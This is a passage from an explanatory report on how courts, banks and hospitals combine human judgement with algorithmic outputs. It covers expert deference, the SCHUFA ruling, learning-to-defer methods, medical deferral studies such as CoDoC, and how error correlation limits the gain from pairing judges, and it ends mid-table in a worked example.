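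There is currently no federal rule. In May 2026 the committee decided unanimously to keep studying the draft. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that panellists at the committee's October meeting struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). Utah has passed its own Rule 707, which largely repeats the state's Rule 702 (Utah Courts, *URE Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

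### Learning from the expert or deferring to her

Screening and questioning assume that a court can assess the expert's method. In 1993 the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether experts should educate the people who decide the facts, or those people should defer to the experts. An expert who educates explains her method until the court can follow her reasoning and judge it. A court that defers accepts her conclusion because she is an expert.

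In a supplementary arrangement, the court can give the result a sensible weight if it can evaluate the method. Otherwise, it seems to have no basis for giving the result any particular weight, and can only accept or reject it. If it accepts the result, its own evidence on that question no longer matters. For example, a judge who always adopts the program's rating gains nothing by asking about the hospital. The arrangement has then become complementary, as it does when a judge simply accepts a parole score.

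Allen (2013) continues to defend education in *The Conceptual Challenge of Expert Evidence*, which describes most trials as educational events in which the people who decide the facts should be able to understand the evidence, deliberate on it and reach rational conclusions. Deference has an additional problem when experts disagree, because jurors who cannot follow either expert may choose the one with the better manner or the longer list of degrees. *Valuing Reasons* argues that legal legitimacy requires a choice that is not arbitrary, and doubts that non-experts who defer to scientists can make one.

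How serious the dilemma is depends on the algorithm. In a few minutes, a judge can learn a formula that adds points for three items, and can then see for herself that it treats a hospital stay like any other absence. Nobody can teach her a model with millions of parameters in the same way. The draft guidance for Rule 707 says that when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been established. But it makes an exception that lets courts rely on a record of results instead of that explanation, if validation studies establish a low error rate and an expert can explain how the developers trained the system.

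### Weighing a result without understanding the method

A farmer who knows no meteorology can still count how often it rained on days when the forecast gave a 70% chance. Her count tells her how much weight the forecasts deserve. Likewise, a judge who knows how often a program gave high ratings to people who missed court, and to people who appeared, can weigh a rating without following the calculation behind it. Her own evidence still matters. With the same hit rates as before, a high rating leads to very different conclusions depending on what she thought beforehand:

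| Judge's estimate before the score | High ratings per 100 such defendants: would miss court | High ratings per 100 such defendants: would appear | Estimate after a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 19 | 14% |
| 20% | 12 | 16 | 43% |
| 50% | 30 | 10 | 75% |

A judge who deferred would treat all three defendants alike. With the table, a court can therefore use a method without either understanding it or deferring to it completely. Some deference remains, because the judge has to trust whoever measured the hit rates. But this trust is more modest, since other people can check a count of missed court dates against court records even if none of them understands the program.

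Biedermann and Lau formally describe this kind of weighing. They define reliance as adding an expert's output to everything else one knows, without letting it dominate, and they treat it as a decision in its own right. For example, a court can rely on a report that the defendant left a mark on the murder weapon without concluding that he is the murderer.

Their account assigns a loss to each way of going wrong. Suppose an examiner's report supports the proposition that the mark is the defendant's. Relying on the report when it is wrong is the worst outcome, so it has a loss of 1. Ignoring the report when it is right has a loss of *r*, a number above 0 and no higher than 1. The other two outcomes have no loss. Let *p* be the probability that the mark is the defendant's, once the court has taken the report into account. The expected loss from relying is then 1 − *p*, and the expected loss from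 ignoring the report is *p* × *r*. Relying has the lower expected loss when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If ignoring a correct report is only a quarter as bad as relying on a wrong one, the threshold rises to 80%. When a report favours the defendant, the worse mistake is to ignore a correct report that would have cleared him. If that is four times as bad as relying on a wrong one, the court should rely on the report when the probability that it is right exceeds 20%. So a court can consistently use evidence for the defence that it would consider too weak for the prosecution.

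Biedermann and Lau test a rule for people who would prefer to decide without probabilities, which is to choose the option whose worst case is less bad. If relying on a wrong incriminating report is as bad as ignoring a right one, the rule doesn't favour either option. If relying on the wrong report is worse, a court following the rule would never rely on an incriminating report, however strong the evidence behind it.

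Biedermann and Lau also separate a method's overall error rate from the accuracy of its output in the case at hand. The overall rate helps a court decide whether to admit a type of evidence, but the court needs the probability that a particular report is right to decide whether to rely on it. The bail judge can contribute here because she knows why the woman missed her court date, which the program's error rate does not reflect. A judge who knew only what the program had used could do little better than defer to it.

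The account's yes-or-no choice about reliance can discard evidence that is too weak to settle the question but strong enough to affect what the judge does. Here, the high rating raised her estimate of the risk from 20% to 43%. With equal losses, the threshold is 50%, so under this account she should not rely on the rating. But the increase might be a good reason to order text-message reminders before the trial. It seems better for a judge who can choose among several conditions of release to keep the 43% estimate and use it. Two judges may also set *r* differently, and they would then give different treatment to defendants with the same score and similar histories.

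In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng asks how judges can screen science, and how juries can decide cases on it, without being experts. He responds to this dilemma by proposing that courts still defer, but to the consensus of the relevant scientific community, instead of judging the science themselves. This works best for old questions that many scientists have studied, such as whether a chemical causes a disease. A county's new flight-risk program may have no such community, only a developer and a few evaluators who have studied it.

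Accuracy may not be decisive. Allen (2015), in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems*, points out that concerns about governance, social effects and the organisation of trials also shape the law on experts. A legal system could therefore accept that a program predicts better than its judges and still require a judge to hear the defendant and give reasons.

### When advice counts as the decision

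In its December 2023 judgment in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on when a score stops being advice. SCHUFA, a German company, uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to meet their payment obligations, and sells the results to banks and other businesses. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights in its formula as a trade secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

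Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court rejected SCHUFA's view that the calculation only prepared a decision that the bank would make. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low.

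The Court was also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not supply one because it did not know the formula. The ruling places the duties that come with automated decisions on the company that knows the formula.

A bank may formally have a supplementary arrangement while its staff defer to the score in practice. Under the judgment, the legal result depends on the practice. The judgment sets no percentage at which a bank begins to draw "strongly" on a score, and a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that it does. A loan officer who refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores may be deferring to the scores, or she may have found the same weaknesses in the applicants' finances herself.

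The bank could find out by having her record her judgement of each application before she sees the score. If she would have refused 97 anyway, the score changed nothing. If she would have refused only 70, the score accounts for the other 27 refusals. She may have been right to change her mind in all 27 cases, because an accurate score can deserve that much weight. But those applicants would have a good argument that the score determined the outcome of their cases, and that the company that produced it owes them an explanation.

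## What happens to accuracy when the work is divided?

When a bank divides loan applications between a program and a loan officer, the gain in accuracy depends on how much their error rates differ between types of case, and on how well the bank can tell the types apart.

### Sending each case to the better party

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases, 800 routine and 200 unusual. The algorithm is better at the routine cases and the person is better at the unusual ones.

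| | Errors in 800 routine cases | Errors in 200 unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 (10%) | 30 (15%) | 110 |
| Algorithm alone | 32 (4%) | 80 (40%) | 112 |
| Each type to the better party | 32 | 30 | 62 |

The totals of 110 and 112 are so close that a manager who compared only those might see no reason to use both parties. The gain comes from the differences within each type. If *w* is the share of cases that belong to a type, *h* the person's error rate on that type and *a* the algorithm's, then

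joint error rate = sum over all types of *w* × min(*h*, *a*) + cost of misrouting

With perfect routing, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 15% = 6.2%. If the algorithm had the lower error rate on both types, the office would route every case to it and would gain no accuracy by involving the person.

Misrouting a routine case raises the chance of an error from 4% to 10%, and misrouting an unusual one raises it from 15% to 40%. If the office misroutes a tenth of each group, it adds 80 × 0.06 = 4.8 errors and 20 × 0.25 = 5 errors, bringing the total to about 72. If it misroutes a share *m* of each group, it makes 62 + 98*m* errors, so the gain over the person alone disappears when *m* reaches 48/98, or about 49%. Sorting the cases by tossing a coin would produce 111 errors, the average of the two parties' totals.

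This calculation may understate the harm from misrouting, because it assumes that the misrouted cases are typical of their group. An unusual case that looks routine may mislead both the routing rule and the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm errs on 80% of the misrouted unusual cases and the person on 20% of the misrouted routine ones, while the party that should have received them would have erred at its usual rate. Misrouting 10% of each group then leaves 88 errors, and the gain disappears when about 19% of each group is misrouted. Misrouting a case that both parties would get wrong adds no errors.

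The office could also get below 62 errors by sorting the cases into more than two types. The algorithm is right in 120 of the 200 unusual cases, probably including some that the person would get wrong. If the two parties' errors were independent within each type, both would be wrong in only about 15 of the 1,000 cases, so a rule that always chose a party with the right answer when there was one would leave only those 15 errors. No real rule could do this, but one that used more types could get closer. If the errors were more correlated, there would be less room for improvement.

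When a person and a program each handle part of a decision, both parts have to be right. For example, a program might estimate whether a loan applicant will repay while an officer checks the documents. If the program is right in 90% of cases, the officer is right in 95%, and their errors are independent, both parts are right in 85.5% of cases. Dividing the work helps if neither could do both parts as well alone.

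### Learning to defer

Cases rarely arrive with labels such as "routine" and "unusual". Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that find a deferral rule from past cases. The training data contain a description of each case *x*, the right answer *y* and the answer *h* that a person gave. From these, the computer learns a predictor *m*(*x*) and a rule *r*(*x*), which is 1 if the case should go to the person and 0 if it should not. The loss on one case is

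loss = (1 − *r*(*x*)) × [*m*(*x*) is wrong] + *r*(*x*) × ([*h* is wrong] + *c*)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the penalty for consulting the person, measured in errors. With *c* at 0.05, the rule should call for consulting the person only where doing so lowers the chance of an error by more than five percentage points. The unusual cases above qualify because consulting the person lowers it by 25 points.

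The simplest approach is to train the most accurate predictor possible and then fit a rule for when it should defer to a person. The alternative is to train the predictor and the rule together, as Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) did in an early paper, *Learning to Complement Humans*. A predictor of limited capacity cannot fit every case well, so it should concentrate on the cases that the person will not handle.

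A computer usually trains a model by making many small adjustments that each reduce the loss slightly. This doesn't work with a count of errors, which jumps from 0 to 1, so researchers use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Wilder and colleagues let the deferral rule take any value *q* between 0 and 1 during training and mixed the two answers in that proportion:

surrogate loss = ℓ(*y*, *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *m*(*x*)) + *c* × *q*

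Here ℓ is a standard measure of how far a prediction is from the truth. Suppose the person is right about a case, and more training would raise the predictor's probability for the right answer from 20% to 80%. If *q* is 0.9, the mixed probability rises only from 92% to 98%. If *q* is 0.1, it rises from 28% to 82%. With the usual logarithmic loss, the second improvement reduces the loss about 17 times as much as the first, so training gives more weight to the cases that the predictor will have to decide.

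After training, the system has to make a definite choice. It consults the person if (1 − *q*) times the predictor's confidence is less than *q*. With *q* at 0.4, it consults the person when the predictor is 60% confident, but not when the predictor is 90% confident.

Wilder and colleagues tested joint training on classifying galaxies and on detecting metastatic breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. On the galaxies, it cut the total loss, including a penalty for consultations, by 21–73% for the simplest version of one design. On the cancer slides, larger models improved by about 2% or not at all. The gains grew when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, because it then mattered more which errors the predictor avoided.

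The cancer slides show how joint training changes a predictor. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors were in a group containing 10% of the slides. The separately trained predictor erred on 29% of that group. The jointly trained predictor made no errors there, but it made more errors on slides that the pathologists almost always read correctly. The data set had only 127 slides, so the difference between the predictors in that group is only about four errors.

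Many later papers look for surrogate losses with mathematical guarantees. The basic requirement is consistency. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) defines a surrogate as consistent if approaching the lowest possible surrogate loss also means approaching the lowest possible deferral loss. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives a bound for a surrogate that separately estimates the probability of each answer and the chance that each expert is right. With one expert and equal weight on the two estimates, the gap to the best deferral loss is at most about 2.8 times the square root of the gap to the best surrogate loss. Halving this bound therefore requires cutting the surrogate gap to a quarter of its size.

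Such guarantees may not help much when data are scarce. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 possible findings. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI guidance 92.3%. A rule that assigned each case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist reached 92.0%. When the rule could also send a case to a radiologist with AI guidance, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. That result came from a simple loss function, while a surrogate loss from the theoretical literature reached at most 94.4%.

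The third option places a supplementary arrangement inside a complementary one, since the radiologist and the AI both assess the guided cases. One of the most successful rules used only the finding in question and nothing from the image, much as the office above knew only the type of case. However, Sun and colleagues pooled the answers of several radiologists into one reader, and no hospital has such a reader. They also suspect that ordinary deferral did badly because the data set was too small. On two larger sets it was more accurate than either party alone, at 95.0% and 95.3%, and the third option raised this to 98.8% and 96.9%, but the researchers had to simulate the guided readings for these sets.

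### Deferral in medical imaging

Hospitals usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed at Google and DeepMind that therefore leaves the software unchanged and adds a separate rule for when to defer to a clinician. For each past case, CoDoC needs the software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the image. It estimates whether the software or the clinician does better at each score, using a chosen weight for missed disease relative to false alarms. It typically accepts the software's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician in between.

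With few past cases, many cut-off scores fit the data equally well, and some will work badly on new patients. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. The smoothing made almost no difference with large data sets, but it outperformed a direct search for cut-offs when the researchers had fewer than 1,000 cases to tune the rule.

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives on British mammograms than the usual clinical process, without missing more cancers, and cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds.

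The tuberculosis results are more useful for understanding when deferral fails. At three screening centres in Dhaka, radiologists and five commercial programs judged whether patients' chest X-rays justified a laboratory test. All five programs did better than the radiologists. CoDoC did not improve the two most accurate programs, but it still improved the other three, raising the share of healthy people correctly cleared by between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points without missing significantly more disease. It consulted a radiologist in about one case in three or four.

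Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two programs. They allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted the rule to the same cases they tested it on. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on the programs alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system. A poor result would rule out deferral based on the confidence score, but a rule that used other information about the patient might still work.

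Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, adapted the CoDoC approach to judge the stage of liver scarring. In three test groups with a total of 341 patients, their system deferred 66 cases to radiologists. Deferral brought the result closer to the true stage, or matched it, in 45 of those cases. But the overall gain was small. On an index of how well the readings ordered patients by stage, the combined system scored 0.92, 0.87 and 0.86 in the three groups, compared with 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85 for the model alone and 0.91, 0.87 and 0.84 for the radiologists. None of these differences is clear evidence of complementary team performance. The hospitals could still save work, since radiologists would read only 8–26% of the scans.

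Both studies used historical records and assumed that a radiologist who received only the deferred cases would read them as accurately as when they were mixed with all the others. A prospective study can test this assumption. In one on breast screening, described in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read about a third of the examinations, and both the cancer detection rate and the recall rate rose by about 15%.

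### Algorithms built for the person's weak cases

Even when a person must make every decision, designers can build the algorithm around the cases that people find difficult. This is formally a supplementary arrangement, but if the person follows the algorithm's advice on some cases and ignores it on others, the result is close to dividing the cases between them, with the person choosing which of them decides each case.

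McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew the job, but only the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, and it did not use the job. Participants could look up how job and personality together determined ability. They needed help mainly with sales and communications, where 60% and 40% of applicants were good, because all engineering applicants were good.

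The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four algorithms or to no advice:

| Algorithm | "Hire" | "Don't hire" | No advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | All types | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | – | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | – | 81.6% |
| Triage | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

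The predictive algorithm gave the best advice for someone who would follow it every time. It recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of them were good. But the good ones included engineers, whom participants could recognise as good without help. Most of the other type E applicants were bad, so the complementary algorithm recommended against hiring type E. Participants often overrode this advice for engineers and did better overall, although the advice was less accurate than the predictive algorithm's if followed every time.

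The best possible score from the algorithm's information alone was 76%, so the complementary algorithm achieved complementary team performance. Stanford University's *Researchers develop AI approach with human decision-makers in mind* describes this algorithm's recommendations as selective, but the algorithm advised on every applicant. The two triage versions withheld some advice. With complementary triage, a perfectly rational participant would have made one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants made about five and did no better than with the simpler complementary algorithm, which suggests that advice that is best in theory may be too complicated to use well.

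The game's designers knew exactly what participants could see and which applicants were good, but an employer would not. For real use, McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from people's past mistakes. If rejecting a good applicant is as bad as hiring a bad one, the algorithm should recommend hiring a type of applicant when at least half of those whom managers rejected would have been good. It should recommend against a type when at least half of those hired were bad, and otherwise give no advice. The first rule is hard to apply because an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

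An algorithm built to compensate for people's weaknesses may also lose their trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, they are less likely to follow the AI the more often it has disagreed with them on confident cases. Suppose the person is right on 50% of the unsure cases and the AI on 80%. If the AI disagrees with the person on 30% of the confident cases, the person follows it on 70% of the unsure ones and gets 71% of them right. If the AI disagrees on only 10% of the confident cases, the person follows it on 90% of the unsure ones and gets 77% right.

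The proposed solution uses two models. The aligned model learns to agree with people on cases where people are confident, and the complementary model learns to be right on cases where people are not. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. As in the routing example, if the misrouting rate is ρ, the expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss when each model gets its intended cases, plus ρ times the loss when each gets the other's.

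Amin and colleagues tested the system on pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects. People alone were right 65.1% of the time. A person working with a standard AI was right 69.1% of the time, and a person working with the two-model system 75.1%. But the two-model system alone was right 82.6% of the time, so the team was more accurate than the person and less accurate than the algorithm. The team's decisions came from a simulation based on a pilot study and the assumption that agreement builds trust, so the result cannot confirm that people behave this way.

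A model aligned with people learns from their own answers, so it will tend to repeat their confident mistakes. A doctor who trusts a system because it agrees with her has learned little about whether it is right. Showing advice only when it is likely to help may avoid this problem. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which AI advice reduced errors by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident.

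### Mistakes that nobody checks

With perfect routing, the office in the first example makes 62 errors, and 32 of them are in routine cases that no person sees. Asking the person to review those cases would add errors if she always trusted her own answer. If the questions are yes-or-no and her errors are independent of the algorithm's, then in 1,000 routine cases she would correct 36 of the algorithm's errors and overrule 96 of its right answers.

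A better remedy is to audit a random sample against a more reliable standard, such as a laboratory test or a panel of specialists. The sample has to be fairly large. If the algorithm's error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, an auditor would expect four errors instead of two in 50 cases, a difference that could easily be chance. In 400 cases, the auditor would expect 32 instead of 16, which is unlikely to be chance. The true answer may also take a long time to establish. In the British mammography data, researchers followed women for 39 months to find out who had cancer.

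In the tuberculosis study, Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no range of scores in which radiologists would have improved the results of the two strongest programs. They suggest using this kind of analysis to identify where radiologists checking a program are least likely to catch its errors. A clinic could then spend more of its auditing budget on laboratory tests.

An institution can also limit which kinds of mistakes go unreviewed. Under the New Zealand accident insurer's plan, the software could not decline claims, so its unreviewed errors would have cost the insurer money rather than deprived an injured person of treatment.

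### Routing rules on unfamiliar cases

A learned deferral rule learns from past cases where the algorithm is weak, so it may fail when new cases look different. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* with about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They compared two learned deferral rules with five methods that estimate the algorithm's uncertainty and defer the least certain images.

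If a rule defers the right images to a doctor, the model's accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the rule defers more. Both learned rules worked when they deferred few images, but one got worse once it deferred more than about 15% of them, and the other once it deferred more than about 40%. One of the rules mainly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not the model could classify them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise to the images, this rule mostly deferred ones that the model would have classified correctly.

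The best of the uncertainty methods, SWAG, held up better on the altered images. It estimates a range of plausible settings for the model's internal weights, runs the image through several of them and measures how much the answers vary. But another well-known uncertainty method, MC dropout, failed even on ordinary images, so measuring uncertainty does not solve the problem by itself. None of the models classified photographs from a different camera well enough to make comparing deferral rules meaningful, so a doctor would have had to read all of those photographs.

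The two approaches can also be combined. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, gave a learned rule information about the model's uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs, the revised rule matched the original's score while deferring 36% of patients instead of 69%.

Software's confidence can help identify its failures on scans from outside its training data, as *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail on the Same External Cases* found for software that outlines liver tumours. Deferring the 30% of scans on which the software was least confident reduced complete failures among the rest from 28.8% to 7.2%. Much of the gain came from removing 22 scans on which the software had marked no tumour, and a much simpler check could have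 caught these. The deferred tumours were mostly small, so a radiologist would receive unusually difficult scans.

Another remedy is to adjust the system to the site where it will be used. When the mammography software performed worse at an American centre, Dvijotham and colleagues retuned only the deferral rule, using local cases with known outcomes. The combined system then found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than the centre's radiologists, without significantly more false alarms, and needed 55% fewer readings. Zheng and colleagues instead adapted the liver model itself to the new scans, which raised its index from 0.73 to 0.85 at one outside hospital. Retuning the rule requires cases with known outcomes, so a hospital cannot do it as soon as a new scanner arrives.

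### Loss of skill

People may lose skill on the cases they no longer see. In the routing example, the person used to handle all 1,000 cases and now sees only the 200 unusual ones. Suppose that after two years her error rate on routine cases has doubled to 20%. With perfect routing, this does not change the total number of errors, and if the office misroutes a tenth of each group, her loss of skill adds only eight. But if the algorithm breaks down and she has to take every case, she would make 190 errors, compared with 110 before the office divided the work.

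Her work on unusual cases could suffer too, because recognising an abnormal scan depends partly on knowing what normal ones look like. If her error rate on unusual cases rose from 15% to 20%, the office would make 72 errors instead of 62. That is still fewer than before, and with perfect routing the office would continue to make fewer errors until her error rate on these cases reached 39%. But she might instead get better at unusual cases, because she would see five times as many of them in the same working hours.

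The deferral studies above cannot show which effect is larger. Most used answers people had given while they still handled every kind of case, and none followed the same people through years of divided work. The studies therefore do not measure the loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about, which remains a serious concern.

The obvious remedy is to keep sending the person some routine cases. If her answers counted as final decisions, 80 such cases would add about five errors, the same as misrouting them. The office can avoid this by letting the algorithm's answers stand and using hers for practice, with feedback once the truth is known. The same cases can be part of the audit sample, so the office has to establish the right answers only once. It is unclear how many cases she would need to stay competent, and the number probably differs between reading scans and assessing loans. An office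 could test her on routine cases before it divides the work, repeat the test every few months, and send her more of them if her error rate rises.

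## When do two methods applied to one problem beat either alone?

In a supplementary arrangement, a bank pays for two judgements on every loan application, one from an officer and one from a program. How much the second judgement adds depends on how often the two err on the same applications and on how the bank settles their disagreements.

### Agreement and disagreement

Suppose a radiologist and a program each decide whether 100 scans show a tumour. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning the program is no more likely to err on the scans the radiologist misreads than on the others. Both are right on 64 scans and both are wrong on 4. They agree on those 68 scans, and their shared answer is right 94% of the time.

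On the other 32 scans, exactly one judge is right. If the hospital tosses a coin each time, it picks the right answer on 16, which brings the total back to 80. The hospital can now put more trust in the answers the judges agree on, but it gets no more answers right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, show that a random tie-break gives the average of the two accuracies. So if one judge is better, tossing a coin is worse than using that judge alone.

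The hospital needs a tie-breaker that does better than chance. A third judge who is also 80% accurate, with errors independent of the other two, would settle about 26 of the 32 disagreements correctly and raise accuracy to 89.6%. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test an arrangement of this kind, in which a second person decides only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree. For two equally accurate judges,

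joint accuracy = accuracy of one judge + share of cases in dispute × (*q* − ½)

where *q* is the share of disputes that the tie-breaker settles correctly. Disputed cases may well be harder than average. A third judge who was right on only 60% of them would raise accuracy to just 83.2%.

A tie-breaker has to be more accurate when one judge is better than the other. In the earlier example of a person who is right in 70 cases and an algorithm that is right in 80, always siding with the algorithm settles 20 of the 30 disagreements correctly. The team therefore beats the algorithm only if its tie-breaker gets more than two thirds of them right.

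### Errors on the same cases

Now suppose the radiologist and the program are each still 80% accurate, but both are wrong on the same 12 scans instead of 4, perhaps because they miss the same faint tumours.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| Joint accuracy with a coin toss | 80% | 80% |
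| Joint accuracy with the third judge | 89.6% | 84.8% |

The radiologist and the program now agree on 84 scans instead of 68, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A hospital would therefore be wrong to treat a high rate of agreement as a sign of quality.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures this overlap. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates, then, as Guo and colleagues set out,

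share of cases both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

With both error rates at 20% and ρ at 0.5, this gives 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%, as in the second column. When two judges are equally accurate, the share of cases they disagree on is proportional to 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves what any given tie-breaker can add. The AI safety study described earlier found error correlations of 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models. At those correlations, the third judge would add 5.7 and 3.8 percentage points here, compared with 9.6 when errors are independent.

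### Which mistakes remain

A hospital can also settle disagreements between the two judges by a fixed rule. It can report a tumour only if both judges do, which Campagner and colleagues call diagnostic scepticism, or if either does, which they call diagnostic alertness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour. Each judge correctly classifies 80% of the patients with a tumour and 80% of those without, and the judges' errors are independent within each group.

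| Rule | Missed tumours | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Both must report a tumour | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Either may report a tumour | 4 | 324 | 328 |
| Third judge settles disputes | 10 | 94 | 104 |

Requiring both judges to report a tumour gives the highest accuracy because tumours are rare, so "no" is usually right when the judges disagree. But this rule misses nearly twice as many tumours as one judge alone, so a hospital that considers a missed tumour much worse than a false alarm may prefer the third judge. If half the patients had tumours, either fixed rule would leave accuracy at 80% and change only the mix of errors.

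Two independent reports of a rare condition can also support a decision that neither could support alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, too low to justify a risky treatment. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%.

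### Following the more confident judge

A hospital can settle disagreements between a radiologist and a program without a third judge by following whichever is more confident. Suppose each is confident about half the scans and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. Each is then right 80% of the time overall. If the program is as likely to be confident about the scans the radiologist is unsure of as about any others, at least one of them is confident about three quarters of the scans. Following the more confident judge then gives the right answer 87.5% of the time.

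If both judges are confident about exactly the same scans, neither is ever more confident than the other, so following the more confident judge is never an option and accuracy stays at 80%. The correlation between their errors would be only 0.14 in that case. A low error correlation therefore does not guarantee that confidence will help, because both judges may be unsure about the same scans.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of combination on photographs. The researchers distorted 1,200 pictures of objects and animals in 16 categories, each at four levels of noise. The 145 participants named what they saw and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five types of neural network, trained to varying degrees on the noisy pictures, assigned a probability to every category. The researchers then used pictures with known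 answers to fit a statistical model of how far to trust the confidence of each judge, human or network, and used the model to combine the answers of pairs of judges on new pictures.

Their model estimated the correlation between two judges' underlying confidence across pictures. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. This measure also showed that a person and a network were less alike than two people or two networks, though it differs from the ρ above, which reflects only whether answers were right or wrong.

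Confidence ratings, together with a correction for the categories that people and networks each tended to confuse, made person–network pairs more accurate. Accuracy rose from 89.5% to 93.3% at the lowest level of noise and from 63.6% to 74.8% at the highest. The networks' confidence contributed more than the people's, probably because a network gave a probability for each of the 16 categories, while a person gave one rating for one answer.

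Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person–network pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This tests whom to choose as the second judge, not complementary team performance. A pair could meet this definition even if the network was less accurate than the person, so an employer with one good human judge may gain more from adding a somewhat weaker program than from adding another person. But the two had to be fairly close in accuracy. A person paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker network, did not always do better than two people.

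The model needs a measure of the machine's confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the model to language models by using perplexity as this measure. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Following the more confident judge worked in the scan example because the hospital knew how the two judges' confidence was related. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked what anyone can guarantee without that knowledge. They assume that each party gives a calibrated probability, so 60% of the cases given a 60% chance turn out to be "yes". A fixed, non-random rule turns these probabilities into a yes-or-no answer and is scored by its share of right answers. They also assume that nobody has data on how the parties' estimates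 relate to each other and to the outcomes.

Under these assumptions, they prove that any rule will be less accurate than every party in some situations unless it in effect always follows the same party. The only real exception to following that party is when another is completely certain.

An example with 24 patients, adapted from the construction in their proof, shows how this can happen. Six of the patients are ill.

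| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | Program's estimate | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ill | 60% | 30% | Healthy |
| 3 | Ill | 30% | 60% | Healthy |
| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 2 | Healthy | 0% | 60% | Healthy |
| 7 | Healthy | 30% | 0% | Healthy |
| 7 | Healthy | 0% | 30% | Healthy |
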